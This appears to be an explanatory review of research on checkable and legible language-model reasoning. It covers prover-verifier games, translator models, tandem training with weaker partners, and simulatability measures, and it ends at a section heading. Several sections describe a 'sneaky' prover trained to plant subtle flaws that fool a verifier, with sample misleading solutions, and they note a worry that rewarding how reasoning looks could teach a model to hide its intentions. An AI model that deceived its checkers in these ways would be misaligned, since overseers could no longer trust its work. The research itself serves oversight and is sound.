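Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models. Their verifier read a problem and a full worked solution, then gave a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution was to be correct. A single language model played both a helpful prover and a sneaky one. They prompted the helpful prover to give a detailed explanation and an answer. They prompted the sneaky prover to also include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out.

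The verifier's utility depends on its errors in judging both kinds of solution:

verifier's utility = −½ × (loss on helpful solutions) − ½ × (loss on sneaky solutions)

The loss is zero only if the verifier gives correct solutions a score of 1 and incorrect ones a score of 0. The prover's utility is

prover's utility = ½ × r(v, q) on helpful solutions + ½ × r(v, q) on sneaky solutions

where v is the verifier's score, and q is 1 if the solution fits its role and 0 if it doesn't. A helpful solution fits if it is correct, and a sneaky one fits if it is incorrect. The reward r can be any function that meets two conditions. A solution that fits its role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher score from the verifier must earn more.

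Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier and the helpful prover form a complete and sound proof system if and only if the players are at a verifier-first equilibrium, which economists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the system is complete and sound, the verifier makes no errors, the helpful prover earns the maximum, and the sneaky prover can't raise its score above zero with any wrong solution, so no player can gain by changing strategy. Conversely, if some wrong solution would get a score above zero, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

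The theorem assumes that the prover can be any fixed function from problems to solutions. A real language model samples its solutions at random, and can represent only some of the possible functions. The proof also assumes that the prover can change its solution to one problem without changing the others, but changing a network's weights usually affects its behaviour on many problems. Training is also not guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently, and Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate, local one.

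A more serious gap is that the proof assumes the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium. This requires a verifier that can classify the solutions perfectly, and the open question is whether a weak model can do that. Anil and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly, by supposing that a complete and sound verifier is available. The theorem is a good reason to design the game this way, but it can't show that a small model can check a large one's work.

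Experiments can't fully establish soundness either, because it has to hold against every prover. Kirchner and colleagues could test their verifiers only against the sneaky provers they had trained. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold against every prover from ones that only limit the average error over a set of tasks.

### One round of training

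The experiments used grade-school word problems with known answers, including 100,000 that Kirchner and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. The prover and verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Both models had a little extra training on mathematical text, some of it written by people. The researchers trained the verifier on half the problems and the prover on the other half.

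Each round begins with training the verifier. The researchers collect solutions to its training problems, half correct and half incorrect. In the first round, these all come from the original prover. In later rounds, some come from the provers of all earlier rounds, in equal shares, presumably so that the verifier can still detect the kinds of misleading solutions those provers produced.

The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones for the same problem. Training turns the difference between two scores into a probability,

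P(solution 1 is the correct one) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

so a lead of 2 points means 88% confidence, and equal scores mean 50%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the solution that really is correct. These scores can be any number, whereas the scores in the theorem lie between 0 and 1. A second term in the loss keeps them centred on zero.

The prover trains next. For each problem, the algorithm randomly assigns it a helpful or sneaky role, and the prover writes a batch of solutions. The verifier scores them, and a program checks each final answer against the known answer. Reinforcement learning then updates the prover, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. In the main experiment, the round stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new prover's solutions are added to the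 next verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Both models start each round from their original weights, so only the mix of solutions changes between rounds.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover reasoned correctly until the last step, where it wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Checking only the arithmetic would catch the first mistake but not the second.

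Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, but its accuracy dropped towards the end of a round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that it dropped because the two provers share one set of weights, so learning to write wrong solutions in the sneaky role may have made the model less accurate in the helpful role. If they are right, part of the accuracy loss comes from training one model to play both roles rather than from making solutions legible.

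### Correct or convincing?

The reward has to combine two things, whether a solution fits its role and how well it convinces the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues had the most success with what they call the signed relative convincingness reward. It subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score to give V′, and then sets

reward = c × h × V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

where c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role.

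The alternative, the correctness-gated convincingness reward, equals the verifier's score if the solution fits its role and −2 otherwise. The table applies both rewards to the same four solutions. The solutions' verifier scores average zero, so V′ equals the score.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative, helpful | Signed relative, sneaky | Correctness-gated, helpful | Correctness-gated, sneaky |
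|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| B, incorrect | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| C, correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| D, incorrect | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

The gated reward follows the theorem. In the helpful role, both correct solutions earn more than both incorrect ones. The signed relative reward breaks the theorem's first condition, because B, a wrong but fairly convincing solution, earns more than C, a correct but unconvincing one.

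Even so, training went worse with the gated reward. The sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly, as intended, but its solutions became convincing only slowly. The prover also didn't take consistently longer to fool the verifier in later rounds, so the verifier wasn't steadily becoming more robust.

Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles drifted into different writing styles. If helpful solutions are nearly always correct and sneaky ones nearly always incorrect, a verifier can score well by recognising the style, without checking the mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. With the signed relative reward, the small model told them apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but was close to guessing throughout the last round. With the gated reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training.

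This fits the hypothesis, though it doesn't prove that style was the cause. The signed relative reward may have kept the roles alike because it gives −1 to every unconvincing solution in either role, which pushes both towards the kind of solution the verifier already scores highly. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the signed relative reward and reused it for the gated one. They also say that the gated reward might have worked with better settings or more rounds.

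### Accuracy, and how weak the verifier can be

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover with a reward only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. After about 8,000 steps, its accuracy fell sharply because the solutions hit the maximum length.

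*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 80% for the model trained only for correctness and 60% for the model trained for checkability, a legibility tax of about 20 points. OpenAI says checkability training achieved half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the model started at roughly 40%. The benefit of checkability training was that people working against a time limit could judge the trained model's solutions about as well as the starting model's.

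The 20-point difference is between models at two particular stopping points in training. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

They also tried verifiers of different sizes. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were also hard to follow. When asked about the age of Shawna's father, one such prover repeatedly wrote that it would define some useful concepts and notation, began treating ages as sums of money, and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

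Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out that badly chosen settings caused the failures at either extreme.

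They suggest that the smallest verifiers may lack the ability to check the work. This is plausible, and *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports similar evidence from much harder questions. It had language models question each other in a similar way, without further training. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the verifier's verdicts were close to chance, which the paper attributes to a lack of subject knowledge. A developer therefore can't rely on one verifier size for every task, because a model that can follow school arithmetic may be useless for research-level chemistry.

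### Solve first, translate afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility. Their prover had to find the answer and present it legibly in the same text, and a model might do better if it could reason in any form and a second model then wrote up the result. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A translator, given the problem and the solver's solution, rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it.

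This required a change to the definitions. Kirchner and colleagues had made correct answers part of completeness. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accepts a solution if it is correct, on the ground that a model can be wrong about some problems and still give checkable proofs for the rest. They add a requirement of faithfulness, which means that the translation must give the same final answer as the solver. (This is not the usual sense of the word.)

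The game is otherwise similar. A faithful translator writes up the solver's answer as convincingly as it can, while a sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer. The sneaky translator's prompt includes the true answer so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee prove that the translator is faithful and the proof system is complete and sound if and only if the game is at a verifier-first equilibrium. Like the earlier theorem, this one assumes that a perfect verifier exists.

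In training, the translator writes four versions of each solution. The verifier scores them, and v′ is a version's score after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The faithful translator's reward depends on whether the solver was right:

| Translation | Solver right | Solver wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the solver's answer | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the answer, score at or below average | −2 | −2 |
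| Keeps the answer, score above average | +v′ | −v′ |

The sneaky translator earns v′ for a wrong answer with an above-average score, and −2 for anything else.

Because the solver is fixed, a faithful translator has to write a justification for a wrong answer whenever the solver is wrong. In the theorem, the translator gets a higher reward when that justification is more convincing. The change of sign in the last row addresses this in training, where a highly convincing justification of a wrong answer gets a lower reward than a moderately convincing one.

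The effect is weaker than it looks. With four versions, none can score more than about 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so the worst possible reward in the last row is about −1.73, while every below-average version earns −2. So even when the solver is wrong, convincing translations earn more than unconvincing ones, and the reward discourages only the most convincing. A penalty smaller than 1.73 for below-average scores would have reversed this at least sometimes.

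Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, for the solver and the translator. For the verifier, they used Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems and tested on 1,024 others.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
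| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers out of 1,024. The accuracy of the solver alone and the solver with a translator differed by a single problem.

### Are the translations easier to check?

The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it, so a translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the answer would also match the solver's 57.0%. The legibility tax is therefore close to zero by construction, and these accuracy figures show much less than they seem to. Whether the translations are checkable matters more, and there is little evidence on that.

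Kim and Lee judged legibility by looking at samples, without running a study with human readers. They found that translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier was improving. But they report the verifier's average scores during training, not how often the final verifier accepts a wrong solution. That acceptance rate matters a great deal because the solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems and the translator writes up those answers too.

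In one worrying published sample, the task is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. An early translation calculates 126 for today, adds 42, and answers 168. The much shorter translation from round 8 gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps but answers 126, so a reader can tell which solution is right only by doing the missing addition. That step is easy here, but a translator that drops the decisive step of a hard proof hasn't made the proof checkable.

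A stricter format might prevent this. *Theoria* (2026) rewrites a solver's answer as a sequence of small changes, each with exactly one kind of justification: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. The verifier judges whether the justification supports the change. Under this rule, the jump from 42 and 126 to 168 would need its own computation.

The comparison with the ordinary game is also hard to interpret. Kim and Lee's version differs from the original in its models, training algorithm and verifier loss, and the sneaky prover could see the correct answer. They stopped the game after round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, whereas they trained the translator for eight rounds. The low accuracy of 22.3% may be partly due to these choices.

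A bigger difference is that the ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning beforehand, while the other system could use up to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) to solve the problem and as many again to present the solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap. A fair test would give the ordinary prover a private scratchpad and show the verifier only the proof. If the prover's accuracy then rose to nearly 57%, the benefit would come from reasoning beforehand, and a separate translator would be unnecessary.

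Even an excellent translation shows only that an answer is right. If the solver had remembered the answer from its earlier training, the translator could still write a flawless derivation, and a reader would be wrong to think that the solver had worked it out that way. This hardly matters to someone who only needs a correct answer, but the translation doesn't help someone who reads a model's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do. Nothing in this training keeps the solver's own reasoning readable.

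Kirchner and colleagues worry that rewarding a chain of thought for how it looks could make a model less accurate and teach it to hide its intentions. A translator avoids both problems because the reward for legibility never reaches the solver.

### Evidence from stronger models

*Neural Interactive Proofs* later tested parts of these methods in a different setting with stronger models, using GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to judge whether a Python program did what its description said. The wrong programs contained small bugs, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the two best versions of the game made the verifier about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. The gain is modest, but the task is harder than school arithmetic. The legibility tax can't be calculated from this experiment because it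 measured the verifier's accuracy, not the prover's success at solving problems.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between improving a verifier of mathematical proofs and using it to train a model that writes them. The resulting model performs strongly on competition mathematics, so this alternating training can work on problems well beyond school level. But the finished model checks its own proofs, and nothing in this set-up rewards it for being clear to a weaker reader.

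*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence about translation. It measures how well a model's explanation helps a reader judge whether the model's answer is right. The paper sorts answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater could judge it correctly without the explanation. The score is the average of the rater's accuracy in each group when the explanation is included. A rater who judges at random or accepts every answer scores 0.5.

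Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, from small open ones to DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, using three smaller language models as raters. On all five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because raters failed to notice those models' wrong answers. This may be because a strong model's few mistakes fall on hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot anyway. The four groups only partly correct for this.

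Zhu and colleagues also followed two models through successive stages of training, this time keeping the questions the same. After one of the models, Tulu 3.1, was trained on preferences between pairs of answers, raters became worse at catching wrong answers that had already fooled them without an explanation. Their accuracy on such cases in grade-school mathematics fell from 0.717 to 0.602. The researchers suggest that this stage made all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

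In mathematics, comparing an explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out where they disagreed helped raters catch errors. For factual questions, adding the results of an outside fact-check helped. Rewriting explanations in a clearer style didn't help raters catch errors.

This challenges the use of a translator, which is given a single solution and has no new information to add. But it doesn't refute it, because Zhu and colleagues prompted models to rewrite the explanations, whereas Kim and Lee trained their translator against a verifier that was also learning. Such training might teach a translator to include the steps that expose a mistake. Still, comparing several attempts would be easy to add to Kim and Lee's method, since they already generated 16 solutions to every training problem and gave the translator only one at a time.

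## What happens when a weaker model must be able to continue the work?

Someone who takes over a solution halfway has to see what it has established and what is left to do, whereas a verifier judges a finished solution. Researchers have trained models for this by handing control to a weaker model at unpredictable moments, so that the stronger model is rewarded only if the weaker one can carry on. They started with chess, where it is easy to measure how much strength a player gives up to suit a partner.

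### Chess with a weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes a tag-team chess game in which a strong engine (the senior) and a weak one (the junior) share each side. A coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it, and the two can't confer. The standard senior was Leela, an open-source engine stronger than any human. The junior was Maia, which imitates human players, here ones at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. Leela can be a poor partner for Maia because it may steer into a position where Maia won't find the good move.

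The researchers built three other seniors. They made Attuned by training Leela's network further on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. The other two, Expector and Tree, needed no new training. Expector looks two moves ahead, averages over which model might be playing them, and picks the move with the best chance of winning. Tree searches ahead using Maia's estimates of which moves are likely and good. Each senior played alongside Maia against a team of Leela and Maia, and most also played ordinary chess against Leela. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

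| Senior | Score with Maia as partner | Score alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Leela | 50% (by symmetry) | 50% (by symmetry) |
| Attuned, trained on Leela's moves only | 52% | 36.5% |
| Attuned | 55% | 12.5% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 0% |

All the new seniors were better partners than Leela but much weaker players. Weakness alone doesn't make a good partner, since Maia did terribly as a senior. Attuned would still play at roughly the level of a strong grandmaster. Its score of 12.5% corresponds to a gap of about 340 Elo rating points, and this version of Leela plays at around 3,050.

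The version of Attuned that learned only from Leela's moves scores 2 points higher than Leela as a partner and 13.5 points lower alone. The full Attuned gains 3 more points as a partner and loses another 24 alone. Expector beats Attuned on both measures, so Attuned lost more strength in training than necessary, although Expector has the advantage of a model of every other player.

This worked because Maia played better with Expector as its partner, which more than offset Expector's own weaker moves. An average move by Expector reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. Maia's average move reduced it by 3.37 points with Expector, 0.84 less than the 4.21 with Leela.

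Some of the benefit came from setting traps for the other team's weak junior, not from being easy to follow. Hamade and colleagues found that Attuned tricked the opposing Maia into mistakes but gave no immediate help to its own. A version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57%. The skill was also specific to the partner. Attuned's score fell to 44% when the junior was a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia but had a very different style, so Leela would have been the better choice.

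### Tandem training

West and colleagues applied the idea to language models, where there is no opponent to trick. Their senior was a version of Llama-2-7b fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and it solved 39% of the test problems. The junior was the ordinary chat version of the same model, which solved 24%. The senior also learned an odd notation from the GSM8K training data, which repeats every calculation inside double angle brackets, as in "8 + 6 = «8+6=14»14".

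Training goes as follows:

1. Both models receive the same problem and begin one shared solution.
2. At the start of each word, a fair coin toss decides which model writes it. Both models then continue from the same text, whoever wrote it.
3. When the solution is complete, a program checks the final answer.
4. If the answer is right, training makes the senior more likely to write that text. If it is wrong, the algorithm discards the solution. The junior never changes.

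The models write two solutions to each problem, with every coin toss reversed in the second. After training, the senior works alone.

Tandem training doesn't need a written definition of legibility. A prompt asking for clear solutions, a set of example answers or a reward for clarity would each require someone to decide beforehand what counts as clear, and that depends on the reader. In tandem training, if a phrase tends to cause the junior to make mistakes, solutions containing it fail more often and training reinforces it less, even if nobody has noticed the problem. West and colleagues didn't write any rule about the brackets into the algorithm. They chose GSM8K partly because they could count the brackets.

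The share of the senior's answers that contained the notation fell from 99% before training to zero within 20 updates. By then the senior's accuracy had fallen to 33%, and it later settled at around 30%, still above the junior's 24%.

In other runs, the researchers prompted the junior in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The senior received its questions in English but switched to the junior's language within 50 updates for German, French and Serbian, and within 80 for Bulgarian. Answering English questions in Serbian makes the senior more legible to its junior, but most people who would ask those questions would find the answers harder to read.

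Dropping the brackets improves legibility only in a very narrow way, because they repeat a calculation that is already on the page and a person would learn to skip them after two or three examples. West and colleagues didn't measure whether the reasoning itself became easier to follow. The senior may also have dropped the brackets by copying the junior, rather than because they made the junior fail. In the main experiment, training reinforced every word of a correct solution, including the junior's, and the junior never used brackets.

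### What caused the loss of accuracy?

Most of the fall from 39% to 33% seems to come from the training algorithm and not from the partnership. When West and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with the senior writing every word itself, accuracy still fell, from 40% to 34%. The notation stayed at 99% in this control, so its disappearance in tandem training was due to the junior. The tandem-trained senior ended up about four points less accurate than the control, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would put the loss at nine.

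West and colleagues think the algorithm did harm by discarding wrong solutions. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model solves 80% of those but only 10% of the hard ones. Eight out of nine solutions it learns from are then for easy problems, so it gradually adapts to those, even though the test set has as many hard problems as before.

They made two corrections. They trained against wrong solutions, with a weight of −0.5, instead of discarding them. They also gave the junior's words a fifth of the weight of the senior's, so that the senior learned mainly from its own behaviour. They chose these weights by how well the pair did together on held-out problems, without looking at the notation. Accuracy then stayed at around 40%, and the brackets still disappeared. With a French-speaking junior and slightly different weights, accuracy stayed above 30%, whereas it had previously settled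 at 22% to 24%.

This is a big improvement, but it doesn't show that the tax is zero. West and colleagues report the control without a junior only for the original algorithm. With an algorithm that learns from its failures, a senior working alone might have scored well above 40%, and the tax is the gap between that unknown score and the result with a junior.

### Tandem training on harder problems

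In a follow-up, *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison using a newer model. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the senior on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior from before training, so a gap opened between them only as the senior improved. The senior learned only from words it had written itself, which rules out direct copying.

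They kept the coin toss at every word because, with a toss only at the end of each sentence, the senior model could keep control by never ending a sentence. Long formulas have few word breaks, so they added an extra toss whenever 32 tokens had passed without one.

In the test, the two models took turns writing whole reasoning steps, which is closer to how people hand over work. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right, averaged over four sets of competition problems.

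| Training | Senior alone | Senior and junior taking turns | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% |
| Correctness only, stopped early | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% |
| Weak penalty for drifting from the junior | 55.24% | 52.09% | 94.3% |
| Strong penalty for drifting from the junior | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% |

The legibility tax is 0.7 points here. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, so the true loss could be zero or a couple of points. The senior model's score barely fell when the junior model wrote half the steps. This gain is also modest, because a model trained only for correctness already kept 94.3% of its score.

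A more informative comparison is with the drift penalty, the KL term that developers often include anyway, here with the junior as the reference model. At β = 0.001 it did not improve handoffs, and at β = 0.1 it lowered accuracy by more than five points. The drift penalty penalizes every departure from the junior's usual output, including departures that solve the problem. Tandem training discourages a departure only if it tends to make the pair fail, so the senior can keep an unusual step as long as the junior can continue from it.

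The model trained only for correctness also used more headings, bold labels and horizontal lines than the junior. The tandem-trained model used more phrases such as "This gives", which connect a step to the one before. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the junior needs such phrases to continue the reasoning, though they didn't test this.

Running two models at once halves the speed of generation. But the tandem-trained model reached its best version earlier in training, so getting there took only 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary model.

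The junior was an earlier version of the senior, which helps. The experiment shows that a model can improve while remaining legible to its earlier version, but not that an unrelated weaker model could follow it equally well. The chess result with Stockfish is a reason to doubt that one could.

### Measuring how far partial reasoning helps

These experiments train one model at a time. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead tested how well weaker models could continue the reasoning of existing models. They collected 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. For each correct chain, they gave a much weaker model the first three sentences, then the first six, and so on, and had it finish the reasoning each time. The main weak models had 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters.

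Their measure is called transfer utility. They sort the portions into bins by how much of the chain each contains, with each bin covering 2% of its length. Then

transfer utility = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_B) / B

where s_b is the share of attempts from bin b that reach the right answer, and B is the number of bins. If a chain has 30 sentences, the weak model gets ten attempts, after 3, 6, 9 sentences and so on. If it fails until it has seen 18 sentences and succeeds from then on, the chain scores 0.5. Reasoning gets a high score if it becomes useful early.

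A second-order version measures how much the point at which the weak model first succeeds varies across chains. It is the entropy −Σ p_b log p_b, where p_b is the share of chains whose first success falls in bin b. When the entropy is high, the first success could come almost anywhere in a chain, so someone handing over work would have little idea when it was safe to stop.

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but ranked 11th out of 12 on transfer utility. QwQ ranked near the top on transfer utility, although it answered 51% of questions correctly. On mathematics, the weak models succeeded when continuing from 60% of the positions in a chain by Kimi-K2-Thinking, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

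Transfer utility also conflicts with brevity. It had a correlation of +0.68 with chain length, so a developer who rewards short reasoning to save money may make that reasoning harder for another model to continue. A plausible explanation is that a model that skips the steps it finds obvious leaves its partner to fill them in.

The correlation with accuracy was still −0.37 after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, so the link does not arise only because more accurate models are more concise. The rankings changed more. Once the researchers removed the part of transfer utility that length could predict, the new ranking correlated at 0.73 with the original across all three subjects, but only at about 0.4 within mathematics and within science. Much of what transfer utility measures in those two subjects is therefore length, which could reflect thoroughness or just wordiness.

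A weak model can also succeed by copying an answer that is already in the chain. In most chains the answer first appeared almost 90% of the way through, but in some it appeared much earlier. When the researchers left out every portion that contained the answer, the ranking still correlated with the original at 0.81. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell the most, from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science. GPT-OSS-120B stayed near the bottom in both, so copying doesn't explain its poor result.

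Roytburg and colleagues then looked at reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores from two general reward models correlated with transfer utility at −0.09 and −0.08. The scores from a third, which grades reasoning step by step, correlated at −0.05. Training on such scores would not particularly favor reasoning that other models can continue.

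### Is the correlation a cost of training?

The figure of −0.39 comes from comparing models from different companies, with different sizes, data and habits. Any of these differences could make a model both more accurate and harder to continue, so the figure doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose by becoming more legible. Its narrow 95% interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling the chains of the same 12 models. A different 12 might give quite a different result. The researchers also capped each response at 8,192 tokens, which may have reduced the accuracy of the wordiest models by cutting them off before they answered.

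Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, come closer to measuring what training for this property costs. They cut a model's solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and have a frozen weaker model finish it. Apart from a small term for correct formatting,

reward = a × (model's own answer is right) + t × (weaker model's answer is right)

In the main experiment, a was 0.1 and t was 1, so the penalty weight λ was 10. Even with a weight this high, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 76.2% with ordinary training. It also scored 77.0% with both weights set to 1. There is no sign of a loss in accuracy, but the gain is too small to mean much, especially since ordinary training scored 76.8% in another of the paper's comparisons.

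The likely reason is that mostly the same solutions earn both rewards. A weaker model is more likely to finish correctly if the partial solution it receives is correct, so the stronger model can't earn the transfer reward by matching the weaker model's mistakes. It could do so if the weaker model had to predict its answer. The stronger model may even learn something extra from the transfer reward, because a solution that goes wrong in its last line can still earn credit for a correct beginning.

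Llama-3.1-8B did worse. On single attempts, its accuracy was 45.0% with the transfer reward and 50.0% without it. But when Lee and colleagues took the most common answer out of 64, the model trained with the transfer reward was more accurate, at 63.4% compared with 59.8%.

They also tracked how well the weaker model could continue the work during ordinary training. Late in training, its success rate fell while the stronger model's accuracy held steady. This fits the correlation across the 12 models and is better evidence that training only for correctness can make reasoning harder to continue. It doesn't show that making the reasoning harder to continue improved accuracy, because accuracy wasn't rising at the time.

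### Continuing without understanding

A junior model can finish a solution correctly without having understood it. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in their own handoffs, because the senior model might repair the junior's mistakes or the junior might partly solve the problem itself.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tried to separate these possibilities. They cut stronger models' reasoning into ten pieces and revealed it to weaker models one piece at a time. Depending on the condition, the weaker model either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first. They then checked whether its first correct answer came before or after the text had stated the answer.

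On AIME, the competition also used to test DeepSeek's models, 94.5% of the weaker models' first successes came only after the answer had appeared when they had to answer at once, so they were mostly copying it. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before the answer had appeared. This is good evidence that partial reasoning can help a weaker model work out an answer itself, though some of those successes needed no help, since the weaker models could solve between 16% and 46% of the problems unaided. On multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, Cheng and colleagues found it hard to separate the effect of the text from what the weaker model already knew.

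Roytburg and colleagues also looked at chains that end in a wrong answer. Weak models did much worse with these chains overall, but they recovered the right answer more often when the chain came from a model with high transfer utility. If weak models only copied, the models with the highest transfer utility should have misled them most.

Continuing a solution is different from checking it. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether complete chains were correct, sometimes after inserting an error. In mathematics, chains from models with high transfer utility led to fewer false alarms, even after controlling for length. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once they controlled for length, and the weak models' judgements were close to chance. The researchers attribute this to a weak model's inability to work out from the chain whether a scientific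 fact in it is true. The model can still use that fact to finish the problem without being able to verify it.

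## Can a model be trained so that its explanations predict what it will do?

Training for simulatability aims to make a model's explanations reveal how it would answer related questions. Partial reasoning may not reveal this, even when it helps another model finish a problem. In this training, the model explains an answer, a predictor uses the explanation to guess the model's answer to a related question, and a correct guess earns the model a reward. The main difficulty is telling whether the explanation led to the correct guess, because a predictor can be right for other reasons.

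### Explanations that leak the answer

A forward simulation test is trivial if the explanation contains the output the predictor has to name. *Evaluating Explainable AI* gives LIME as an example, a popular method that approximates a model's behaviour around one input with a simple formula. LIME also shows the model's predicted probability, so a user can read the answer from the explanation. The researchers avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another.

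Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the explanation and the test on the same input and corrected for leakage statistically. They used a small language model, T5, as the predictor. It guessed the other model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone was enough for a right guess, they counted it as leaking. Their score is

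adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations) + ½ × (gain for the rest)

where the gain is the predictor's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak the answer, and these raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 99%. The other 100 mislead the predictor and lower its accuracy from 70% to 40%. The predictor is right 93% of the time overall, and the explanations seem to add 14 points on average. But the adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (19 − 30)/2 = −5.5. Something like this happened with one of the paper's models, which explained its judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. T5 predicted the model's answers with 94% accuracy, but the adjusted score was −15.8.

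Leakage isn't a fault in itself, since it is hard to explain an answer well without hinting at it. T5 classified 97% of the human-written explanations for the same task as leaking. But this makes the correction fragile, because half the score then depends on the remaining 3%.

Hase and colleagues also tried to train for the property, with

reward = α × P(answer | input, explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer | explanation)

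where P is the probability the predictor gives to the model's answer, and α sets the balance between helping the predictor and avoiding leaks. With the more stable of their two training methods, the adjusted score changed significantly in only one of four cases, from −15.8 to −10.1, so those explanations were still misleading. No loss of accuracy was statistically significant either. The largest was 3.4 points, though, and an experiment this noisy could easily miss a real loss of that size.

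### Predicting the answer to a different question

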